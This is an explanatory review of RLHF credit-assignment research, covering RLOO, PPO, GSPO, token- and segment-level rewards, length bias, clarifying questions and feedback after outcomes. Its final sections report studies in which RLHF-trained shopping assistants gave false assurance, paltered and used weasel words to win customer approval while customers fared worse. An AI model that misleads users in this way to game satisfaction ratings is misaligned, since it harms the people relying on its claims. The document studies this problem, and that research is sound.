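If four answers about eggs earn rewards of 1, 0.6, 0 and 0, the baseline for the best one is the average of the other three, 0.2, and its advantage is 0.8. A response's own reward does not affect its baseline, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. RLOO also saves memory because it needs no value function, whereas PPO can require developers to load four models at once.

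In early 2024 PPO was still the standard algorithm for RLHF, and Ahmadian and colleagues tested which of its parts were necessary. They first varied how much PPO relied on its value function's predictions instead of actual outcomes. The reward was highest when PPO didn't rely on the predictions at all, and it fell steadily as reliance increased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and removing it slightly improved the results.

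They then compared complete methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and dialogue based on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The policies started from one of two open models, Pythia-6.9B or Llama-7B. For each task and starting model, every method that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with reference answers on 1,000 test prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

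| Method | Unit of action | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversations (Pythia) | Conversations (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | Response | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Ahmadian and colleagues put the advantage over PPO at 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points. The larger figure is the lead of vanilla policy gradient, which still treats each token as an action. It keeps a learned baseline for each token but drops PPO's clipping and partial reliance on predictions. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing parts of PPO, not from treating the whole response as one action.

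Comparing REINFORCE with vanilla policy gradient is a fairer test of the framing. REINFORCE, which models only full responses, had win rates 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points higher. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about ±3 points, so the two methods nearly tied, as the equivalence predicts. This result supports the researchers' conclusion that modelling partial responses is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that modelling them does harm.

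PPO's result with Llama may reflect that particular run more than PPO itself. Its replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE, 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 may have favoured longer replies, although DPO's were the longest and still won less often than RLOO's. PPO and RLOO trained against the same reward model, so the difference in their lengths also shows how much the details of an algorithm can matter. The researchers did not use human judges or check for over-optimisation, so their study can't establish whether any of the extra length was padding.

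### Whole-response methods since 2025

Reasoning models, which can generate tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, gave developers a new reason to work with whole responses. Developers often reuse a batch of responses for several updates. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated them, so the algorithm corrects for the change with an importance ratio, the probability under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. GRPO calculates this ratio separately for every token.

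Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blamed these token ratios for training runs that collapsed and could not be rescued. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that a ratio based on a single sampled token can't correct for a change in the policy, and that it adds noise which builds up over long responses. Their principle is that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their method, GSPO, therefore uses one ratio for the whole response:

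$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The exponent keeps the ratio on the same scale for long and short responses. If every token in a 100-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 2.7 times as likely, but *s* is only 1.01. GSPO clips whole responses according to this ratio and gives all the tokens in a response equal weight.

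The Qwen team tested GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its experts, or subnetworks, for each token. A single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed a workaround that kept the choice of experts fixed. GSPO trained stably without it and achieved better results than GRPO for the same compute, even though it excluded roughly a hundred times as many tokens from its updates. Alibaba later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

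This success may come mostly from clipping whole responses rather than from weighting by the whole-response ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of GSPO with and without the ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both. The reward curves mostly overlapped, though the paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

Five months after GSPO, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, another paper from the Qwen team, returned to a calculation that works token by token. Its aim is still to maximise the reward for the whole response. If the ratio for token *t* is 1 + δ_t, with δ_t small, the ratio for the response is approximately:

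$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \;\approx\; 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

The right-hand side leads to an ordinary token-level objective, so that objective is a good substitute for the whole-response one as long as the policy has barely changed. If each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.01% more likely, the exact ratio is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. If each becomes 0.1% more likely, the exact ratio is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.

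The researchers tested this account on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter model, in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. When they used each batch for a single update, the most stable method was a basic policy gradient with a correction for the difference between the generating and training programs. Training collapsed quickly without that correction, and dividing the loss by response length made the results worse. When they reused batches for several updates, they also needed clipping and a fixed choice of experts to keep training stable. They left out value functions because they had found no general way to make them reliable, and they clipped individual tokens because it worked well enough.

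Developers still use GSPO to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *ACLArena* (2026) uses it for every stage of agent training, and *Glasseek* (2026) builds on it to train agents that search for information. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues propose a whole-response version of PPO for reasoning tasks, arguing that assigning credit to tokens becomes unstable over long chains of reasoning. *HISPO* (2026) acknowledges that GSPO is more stable but criticizes it for treating an entire chain of reasoning as one unit.

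This research shows that whole-response methods work at scale. It deals mainly with reasoning and agents, and the researchers judge their methods by stability and benchmark scores, so it does not directly test whether these methods cause padding in chat.

### What the argument takes for granted

The equivalence holds for any final reward, including a bad one. Under a weak KL penalty, raters' slight preference for padded answers still leads the model to pad almost every answer, whichever framing developers use. By this argument, the single-action framing does not cause the padding, but the argument depends on the assumption that the final reward is worth maximising.

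Treating the whole response as one action also assumes that the conversation ends with the response. In standard RLHF, the next prompt comes from a fixed set and doesn't depend on the model's response. In a real conversation, a cook who gets a vague answer may ask again or give up, and the model can't predict which. The gradient formula still holds for a longer exchange because the cook's behaviour doesn't depend on the model's parameters, but the exchange is no longer one choice by the model. Zheng and colleagues provided a version of GSPO for multi-turn conversations that can give tokens different advantages. Lambert expects that discounting may matter again for agents that run code or browse the web, since each step can have separate consequences.

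## The case for rewarding smaller parts of a response

A single reward for a whole response does not show which sentences were responsible for it. Over many samples, the updates that make neutral filler more or less likely cancel out, but a training run has a limited number of samples. Researchers who want to reward smaller parts of a response argue that learning from a single score is slow and noisy.

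Suppose that half of all egg answers mention cold water. These answers get a reward of 1 in 45% of cases and 0 otherwise, while the others get a 1 in 35% of cases. The baseline is the average reward, 0.4. Each response pushes a parameter that sets the log-odds of mentioning cold water by an average of 0.025 in the right direction, but individual pushes have a standard deviation of about 0.24. It takes nearly 100 responses for the accumulated signal to be as large as the noise.

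A compliment that doesn't affect the reward gets about as much noise as the rest of the response but no signal, so roughly half of all batches reinforce it by accident. Only chance and the KL penalty can undo this later, so a run can end with either more padding or less than it began with.

The noise grows with length. If a score is the sum of independent, equally variable contributions from 20 sentences, an update based on the total has about 20 times the variance of one based on a single sentence's contribution, so learning equally well about that sentence takes about 20 times as many responses. Rewarding smaller parts reduces that number by less in practice, because the token-level framing credits each token with all the reward that comes after it. An opening compliment would still get credit for everything that follows, and only the good wishes at the end would get just their own reward.

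### A value for each token

DPO's loss compares the probabilities of two complete responses, but *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that this loss can also be read as learning a value for every token.

Let *s_t* be the prompt and all the tokens before token *t*. *V*\*(*s_t*) is the most that the policy can expect to earn from that point on, after the KL penalty. *Q*\*(*s_t*, *y_t*) is the corresponding value of adding token *y_t* and then continuing in the best way. The best policy and the two values are related by:

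$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t) = e^{(Q^*(s_t,y_t)-V^*(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad Q^*(s_t,y_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's own reward plus the change it makes to the policy's expected future reward. If the only reward comes at the end of an answer about eggs, and writing "Six" raises the expected future reward from 0.4 to 0.9, that token has a value of 0.5. A compliment that leaves the expected future reward at 0.4 has a value of zero.

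Adding up these values over a response cancels the intermediate *V*\* terms, leaving the total reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so that term drops out and the loss is the same in both framings.

The derivation assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum of the token rewards, that each token fully determines the next state, and that no reward follows the end of the response. It describes the optimum, but with limited comparisons, how well the learned values match the true ones depends on the data. A comparison of two responses constrains only their totals, so the values of single tokens depend on how the model generalises from other pairs.

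The evidence that DPO assigns credit sensibly is a handful of examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's token values changed mainly at the two errors.

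Rafailov and colleagues also used beam search, which extends several promising partial responses at once, to find responses with a high probability under the trained model. In their account, this amounts to searching for high reward. With five beams, win rates rose by 10 to 15% over ordinary generation. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and won less often, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour length. The researchers regard this as a sign of over-optimisation. Having a value for every token therefore did not prevent padding.

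### A proof that token rewards save samples

*DPO Meets PPO* proves that token rewards can make the best response much easier to find. In its set-up, a strong language model acts as the judge. A token's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives it, and a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. The learner may submit any response and see either the total or the reward for each token.

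With a vocabulary of *A* tokens and responses of *H* tokens, a learner who sees only totals has to try all *A^H* responses. With token rewards, the number falls to

$$A^{\min\{\xi+1,\,H\}}$$

where ξ is a number such that the judge gives at least one response a probability of *A*^(−ξ) or more. The token rewards show where a response's running probability first drops below that level. No response with the same beginning can be the best one, so the learner can discard them all at once. With two tokens, a length of three and ξ equal to 1, token rewards cut the number of trials from eight to four. With ten tokens, a length of 20 and ξ equal to 2, they cut it from 10²⁰ to 1,000.

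The proof assumes exact rewards and a learner that cannot infer anything about one response from another. The second assumption exaggerates the advantage of token rewards, because real policies generalise. A policy that learns to answer one question about eggs directly will probably answer the next one directly too. The proof also assumes that token rewards are available, whereas raters only compare whole responses.

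The paper's practical method takes its token rewards from a DPO-trained model and then runs PPO on them. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, it achieved a length-corrected score of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, its style-corrected score was 20.3%, compared with 16.2% for PPO. It also matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. But the two methods differed in their rewards as well as in the unit they rewarded, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding tokens. The method also keeps a score for the whole response, added at the last token, because it helps prevent extremely long or short answers.

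### Whole responses, sentences, segments and tokens

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, varied the size of the action. They argue that tokens are too small to score, because a token may be only part of a word and its meaning depends on what comes later. They instead score segments, which are short runs of tokens that each form a unit of meaning. A new segment starts wherever the model before RLHF is uncertain about the next token, meaning that the entropy of its prediction is above a cutoff. In their tests, the cutoffs that worked well gave segments of about three to seven words.

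The researchers had no ratings of single segments, so they trained a reward model to score each segment such that the average score over a response predicted which response raters had preferred. They trained equivalent reward models for the other units and ran PPO with each one. They also counted commas and colons as sentence endings, so many of the "sentences" in this experiment were clauses. The table gives the results for Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

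| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard | Average length (tokens) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 490 | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 623 | 7.46 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 | 32.8% | 671 | 7.51 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 | 7.65 |
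| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 | 27.2% | 533 | 7.58 |

Rewarding segments gave the best score on every test, with answers 4% longer than those from rewarding whole responses on AlpacaEval and 5% shorter on Arena-Hard. Rewarding sentences made AlpacaEval answers 21% longer and raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled one, which suggests that much of the apparent gain came from length. Rewarding tokens gave the shortest answers of the four settings and scored clearly lower on Arena-Hard than rewarding whole responses. Neither rewarding sentences nor rewarding tokens was a general improvement on rewarding whole responses.

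The ranking changed with two other starting models, for which the researchers left out sentences.

| Starting model and unit | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini, whole response | 19.4% | 1,542 | 19.5% | 524 |
| Phi3.1-mini, segment | 26.2% | 1,795 | 28.5% | 585 |
| Phi3.1-mini, token | 22.5% | 1,687 | 23.2% | 525 |
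| Llama-3-8B, whole response | 21.2% | 2,218 | 18.7% | 513 |
| Llama-3-8B, segment | 25.1% | 2,264 | 30.4% | 616 |
| Llama-3-8B, token | 23.8% | 1,744 | 26.0% | 622 |

Here, token-level rewards beat whole-response rewards on all of these scores. Segment-level rewards still did best, but the answers were 16% longer than with whole-response rewards on AlpacaEval with Phi3.1-mini, and 20% longer on Arena-Hard with Llama. Rewarding smaller units improved the scores in most of these comparisons but had no consistent effect on length.

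Each unit had its own reward model, so changing the unit changed what was rewarded as well as how often. Two hybrid runs on Phi3-mini partly separate these effects. When the whole-response reward model scored segments, the policy did worse than before training, with a length-controlled score of 14.4% and answers of only 691 characters. When the segment reward model gave one score at the end, the result was 27.2% and 2,079 characters, almost the same as ordinary whole-response training. With the segment reward model, rewarding each segment rather than giving one final score raised the length-controlled score by about four points. But those two runs had different objectives, because the final score was the average over segments, while PPO maximises the sum when each segment is rewarded separately.

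Summing segment rewards can encourage padding. Suppose two useful segments score 1 each and a filler segment scores 0.4. Adding the filler lowers the average from 1 to 0.8 but raises the sum from 2 to 2.4, so a policy that maximises the sum would include it. If developers first subtract 0.6 from every segment's reward, the filler lowers the sum from 0.8 to 0.6. Yin and colleagues subtract the typical reward for the segment's position in the response, then divide by the typical spread. Without this step, answers grew from 2,257 to 2,446 characters and the length-controlled score fell from 31.1% to 19.6%.

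They also tested their reward models on an answer about earthquakes that repeated one sentence. The segment model scored the repetitions low every time, but the token model still gave high rewards to some of the repeated words, even though they were padding.

### Distributing credit without new ratings

Two methods from 2026 keep the existing rewards and change only which tokens get the credit. The first, from July, is a compromise between sentences and tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, delete a word from one sentence at a time and record how the reward model's score changes. From these changes they calculate each sentence's share of the credit, and a small network then divides the share among the sentence's tokens. Every token gets the response's advantage *A*, adjusted by its weight *w_t*:

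$$A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\big(w_t/\bar w\big)\Big]$$

Here *w̄* is the average weight, λ sets how much the weights matter, and clipping limits extreme values. The weights are never negative, so training still makes a compliment in a good answer more likely, but by a smaller amount.

The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with one fixed reward model. Weighting only tokens made the policy less stable at higher learning rates and moved it further from the reference model than weighting only sentences did, with a KL divergence late in training of 0.0090 compared with 0.0062. Weighting sentences and then tokens won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%. This combined method also beat weighting only sentences by 54.5% to 35.4% and weighting only tokens by about 49% to 42%. Sentence weighting alone therefore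 seems to have helped stability more than quality.

Chen and colleagues do not report answer lengths. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, which favours longer responses more than people do, so the win rates cannot show whether the method reduced padding. Each training step also took 81.5% longer than in ordinary RLHF.

The second method, from October, is for training with several checkable rewards at once. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, give the example of a database query that uses ">=" where it should use ">". The query has the right format and runs, but returns the wrong result. Standard methods spread the credit and the penalty evenly over all the tokens. The new method runs the model over its own response twice, once with the information behind a particular check, such as the correct query, and once without it. The tokens whose predictions change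 most are the ones relevant to that check. With *q_{k,t}* as the size of the change for reward *k* at token *t*, and *q̄_k* as its average over the response, the weight is:

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

In this formula, β is the share of the credit assigned according to relevance, not the KL penalty. The researchers set it at one half. The weights average 1, so they don't change each reward's total.

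A control experiment shows that it matters which tokens get the credit. On database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.6% accuracy with evenly spread credit, 73.2% with the new method, and 71.0% when the new method's weights were shuffled among the tokens. The new method also sped up learning. After ten training steps on tool use, a small model produced the required format in 97% of cases, compared with 2% under evenly spread credit.

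Zhai and colleagues conclude that the gain grows with the number of rewards. In the final results for tool use, which has two rewards, the gain was close to zero. For database queries, which have three, the gains were 1.3 and 1.6 points. After training with five to thirteen rewards, the gains on IFBench, a test of following instructions, were 2.4 and 3.2 points. This pattern depends on the choice of test, because the gains averaged over all the instruction-following tests were only 1.2 and 0.7 points, less than for database queries. The tasks also differ in many ways besides the number of rewards.

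In this study, a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to database questions became 40% shorter than under even credit. The researchers attribute this to giving less of the reward to reasoning that did not affect the query. The egg example shows how this could work. Under even credit, the push towards adding good wishes after a correct answer was 0.3 × 0.42 and the push towards stopping was 0.7 × 0.18, so the two cancelled. If the good wishes get half weight and stopping gets full weight, the balance is 0.063 − 0.126 = −0.063, and good wishes become rarer. After a wrong answer the signs reverse, so the benefit depends on the policy being right often enough. The study also used programs to check database queries, and nobody has shown the same shortening for chat answers scored by a reward model. The method needs a check whose basis developers can write down.

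### How averaging can lengthen answers

An implementation can also lengthen answers when nothing in the reward favours length. In its standard form, GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the first update on a batch follows the gradient of:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} A_i\,\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

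Here *G* is the number of responses to the prompt, and *T_i* and *A_i* are the length and advantage of response *i*. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, the penalty per token is 0.01 for a 100-token answer but only 0.0025 for a 400-token answer.

Suppose also that the policy has written 100 tokens of a wrong answer and is equally likely to stop or to ramble on for another 300. Both choices lead to the same advantage, so their effects on the log-odds of rambling should cancel on average. With the division by response length, however, the push on those log-odds is −0.00125 when the policy rambles and +0.005 when it stops. The average is about +0.0019, so wrong answers grow longer. For correct answers the effect is reversed, because shorter ones get more encouragement per token.

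Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their correction replaces each response's length with one constant for all responses. They also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. The corrected version used fewer tokens, especially in wrong answers, and kept its performance on reasoning problems.

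The growth can be small. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R2PO*, measured answers to 100 grade-school mathematics questions early and late in a GRPO run. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at 212. This increase fits the explanation, but the model got about four in five such questions right, so the averages for wrong answers probably come from about 20 responses. The researchers' own method also divides by length, yet its wrong answers averaged 282 tokens, so the division alone does not determine how much answers grow.

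Yin and colleagues found a much larger effect when they kept the segment reward model fixed and changed how PPO assigned each segment's reward to its tokens. Answers averaged 2,257 characters when they split the reward evenly, 2,666 when they gave it all to one token, and 1,795 when they gave every token the full amount. A developer who saw only the longest answers might well have blamed the reward model for their length.

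### Where finer rewards come from

Raters judge whole responses, so rewarding smaller parts requires another way to assign the rewards. A DPO model or a segment reward model infers them from the raters' comparisons. Chen and colleagues derive them from how a reward model's score changes when words are deleted, and Zhai and colleagues rely on checks that exist only for some tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing up a score cannot correct a bias in it. If the reward model overvalues length, a padded answer still gets too high a total reward.

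Another risk of rewards that do not have to add up to a fixed score is that the policy can benefit from the same error many times. Suppose a token reward overvalues polite filler by 0.02 per token. A hundred extra tokens then add 2 points, enough to win 88% of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer. A whole-response reward model can make an equally large error, but it scores the padded text as a whole and can mark it down for repetition. Defenders of finer rewards can answer that a good segment model also marks repetition down, as in the earthquake example, and that a more accurate signal reduces the role of chance.

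To separate the effect of action size from that of reward content, researchers would have to use the same reward model, algorithm, KL penalty and averaging over tokens in four runs. Each run would give a response the same total reward but divide it differently: all at the end, by sentence, by segment or by token. Since both framings have the same best policy when the totals match, any differences should be in speed and stability and should shrink as training continues. Repeating the runs with a reward model less biased towards length would show how much of the padding comes from the reward. People would also need to judge the answers, because length alone does not show which words were useful. Chen and colleagues came closest to this experiment, with one reward model and several units, but their weights change both the direction and the noise of the updates, and they did not measure length.

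## The case for judging a response by what follows it

Another objection to treating a response as a single action is that the response is judged too early. Rewarding individual sentences or tokens doesn't solve this, because those rewards also end with the response. A reply's value may become clear only later, when the user answers a question, asks again or acts on the advice. Clarifying questions are undervalued most, because they contain no answer and a rater who sees nothing further will score them low. A model trained on immediate judgements does better by padding its response to cover every possible meaning of the request, or by evading the question with a general statement that fits them all.

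### One ambiguous request, judged twice

Suppose a cook asks, "How long should I boil an egg?" The right time depends on whether the cook wants a soft or hard yolk, whether the egg comes from the fridge, and whether it goes into cold or boiling water. That makes eight cases, and the most common one applies to 40% of cooks. The model can give the time for the most common case, list all eight times with explanations, advise boiling the egg until it is done to taste, or ask about the yolk, the fridge and the water.

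The table gives invented scores for each reply. For the later judgement, a cook who ends up with the right time counts as 1, minus 0.1 for each extra message they have to write and 0.3 for reading the long list. Cooks with the wrong time find out only when they open the egg. After the general advice, half the cooks give up, and the rest ask again and get the list.

| Reply | Judged at once | Judged two turns later |
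|---|---|---|
| The most common time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All eight times | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| General advice | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A question | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Training on the immediate scores favours the list. If developers then subtract 0.3 from the list's score for length, it drops to 0.4 and the general advice scores highest, so a penalty meant to reduce padding leads to evasion. Training on the later scores favours the question.

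Asking a clarifying question isn't always best, even when later turns count toward the score. If 95% of cooks meant the same thing, giving the cooking time for it would score 0.95, compared with 0.9 for asking. With only two possible meanings, the reply could also cover both in one line, such as "six minutes for soft, ten for hard." And a rater who foresaw how the conversation would go could give the question 0.9 before seeing the next turn, so the objection to immediate ratings depends on raters failing to predict where a reply will lead.

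### Learning to ask

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters prefer complete but presumptuous answers to clarifying questions. They did not test this on human raters, but they tested a different way of choosing between replies. A simulated user answers the model's question, the model responds again, and the user prefers whichever first reply led to the answer the user wanted. Several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, judge the replies to each request. A direct answer wins ties, to discourage needless questions.

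The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 short factual questions, about 60% of them ambiguous. In the main comparison, the models always asked a question before answering. The training pairs stayed the same, and only the method for picking the better question changed. Scores are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found.

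| How the better question was chosen | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Reward model fitted to single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Whether the next answer was right | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Choosing questions by looking one exchange ahead gained 4.4 to 5.6 points over choosing them with the ordinary reward model. An immediate score is therefore a poor way to decide which question to ask. Every candidate was a question, so the comparison can't show that answers get higher immediate scores than questions.

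Learning when to ask a clarifying question was harder. When a version of Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it answered 44% of the questions directly. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same share of direct answers.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to writing, coding and mathematics. Their reward for a reply *m* is the average score of the conversations that might follow it:

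$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f)\big]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *f* is a possible continuation, in which a language model simulates the user for a few turns. *R*\* adds task success to an AI judge's rating of engagement and subtracts a penalty for length.

In one example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code at once, but the code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another reply first asked about the user's preferences. The reply with code scored higher on immediate helpfulness, but the question scored much higher when the reward took the next two or three turns into account.

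*R*\* penalizes length, so shorter conversations alone would not show that including future turns mattered. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained a model with the same reward but no future turns. It did worse on document editing than the versions trained with future turns. In a study of 201 people writing documents, those who used the model trained with future turns reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original Llama model.

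The model also learned to ask too many clarifying questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. A needless question delays the answer and can itself be a form of evasion.

Later methods reward the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure how much the user's reply *u* helps a fixed copy of the model predict the right answer *a*:

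$$\log P(a \mid h, u) - \log P(a \mid h)$$

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the model earns log 4, or 1.39. It also earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. On questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones, whereas after supervised fine-tuning alone it never asked.

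*When and What to Ask* (2026) sets its rewards by hand, from −2 for answering too early to +1 for a question that covers all the missing information. Such bonuses reward the model for asking, whatever the question leads to, so developers have to know in advance which requests need a question.

### Feedback after the consequences

Some consequences of a response appear only after the conversation ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate a conversation as it ends are partly predicting how the advice will turn out, and that a model can raise its rating by making them too optimistic.

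They tested this with a shopping assistant. A simulated customer wants one feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask which of three products have it. Buying a product without the feature has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. Buying a product with the feature has a utility equal to the lowest price among such products, divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough gets 0.8.

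One version of the assistant learned from ratings that the simulated customer gave at the end of the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the requirement. With PPO and Llama 2, the version trained on immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its utility was −0.71. The version trained on feedback after the outcome received a rating of 0.41 and had a utility of 0.18.

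The researchers then had 200 people use assistants based on Llama 3.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the ratings at the end of the conversation would have thought the two assistants equally good.

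Liang and colleagues also work out how far ahead a rater needs to see. If the rater sees *N* steps of the outcome, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount for each further step and the rewards lie between *r*_min and *r*_max. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ at 0.9, the limit falls from 9 with no steps to about 1.1 with 20 and 0.05 with 50. This covers only what the rater hasn't yet seen, and it assumes that the outcomes shown are accurate.

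### False assurance in place of "I don't know"

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, examines what assistants trained on immediate satisfaction told their customers. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth. In 1,200 shopping scenarios, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not specify. The table shows what the Llama 3 assistant claimed before and after RLHF.

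| What the assistant knew | Before: has it | Before: unknown | Before: lacks it | After: has it | After: unknown | After: lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

When the listing did not give the answer, false assurance rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, and admissions of not knowing fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. For Llama 2, false assurance rose from 22.3% to 79.1%, and admissions of not knowing fell from 61.7% to 10.9%. Meanwhile, the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, which the researchers describe as a 48% increase.

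To check whether the model had simply become confused, they asked it separately whether the product had the feature and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They then calculated

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

where *r* is the correlation between that probability and the model's claims to customers. The index is near 0 when claims follow the model's own estimates and near 1 when they are unrelated to them. It rose by 0.285 after training, which suggests that the model's claims had drifted away from its own estimates.

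An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, also looked for four kinds of misleading language in three tests: the shopping scenarios, 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, and a set of political questions. The table gives the increases after RLHF.

| Kind of language | Shopping | Assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance) | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
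| Weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering (true statements that mislead) | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

After training, the assistant stopped admitting ignorance and used more noncommittal words. In one scenario, a customer insisted on a television with HDR, a feature that none of the three listings specified. Before training, the assistant replied that it had no information about HDR, though it still recommended a set. Afterwards, it called two sets "likely" to have HDR and suggested that they "might" suit. Both replies express doubt, but only the first tells the customer that the information is missing. Penalising every expression of doubt would therefore discourage honest admissions as well as vagueness.

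Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, hurt customers more than vagueness did. With the other three kinds of language held constant, paltering lowered utility by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. Weasel words lowered it by 0.15 before training and had no clear effect afterwards.

The study also tested larger models under different prompts. Telling them to reason before replying increased empty rhetoric and paltering, although most models used fewer weasel words. Asking them to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased all four kinds. On questions of political opinion, weasel words appeared in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's. There were no pre-RLHF versions of these two models to compare, so these last figures don't establish that RLHF caused the weasel words.

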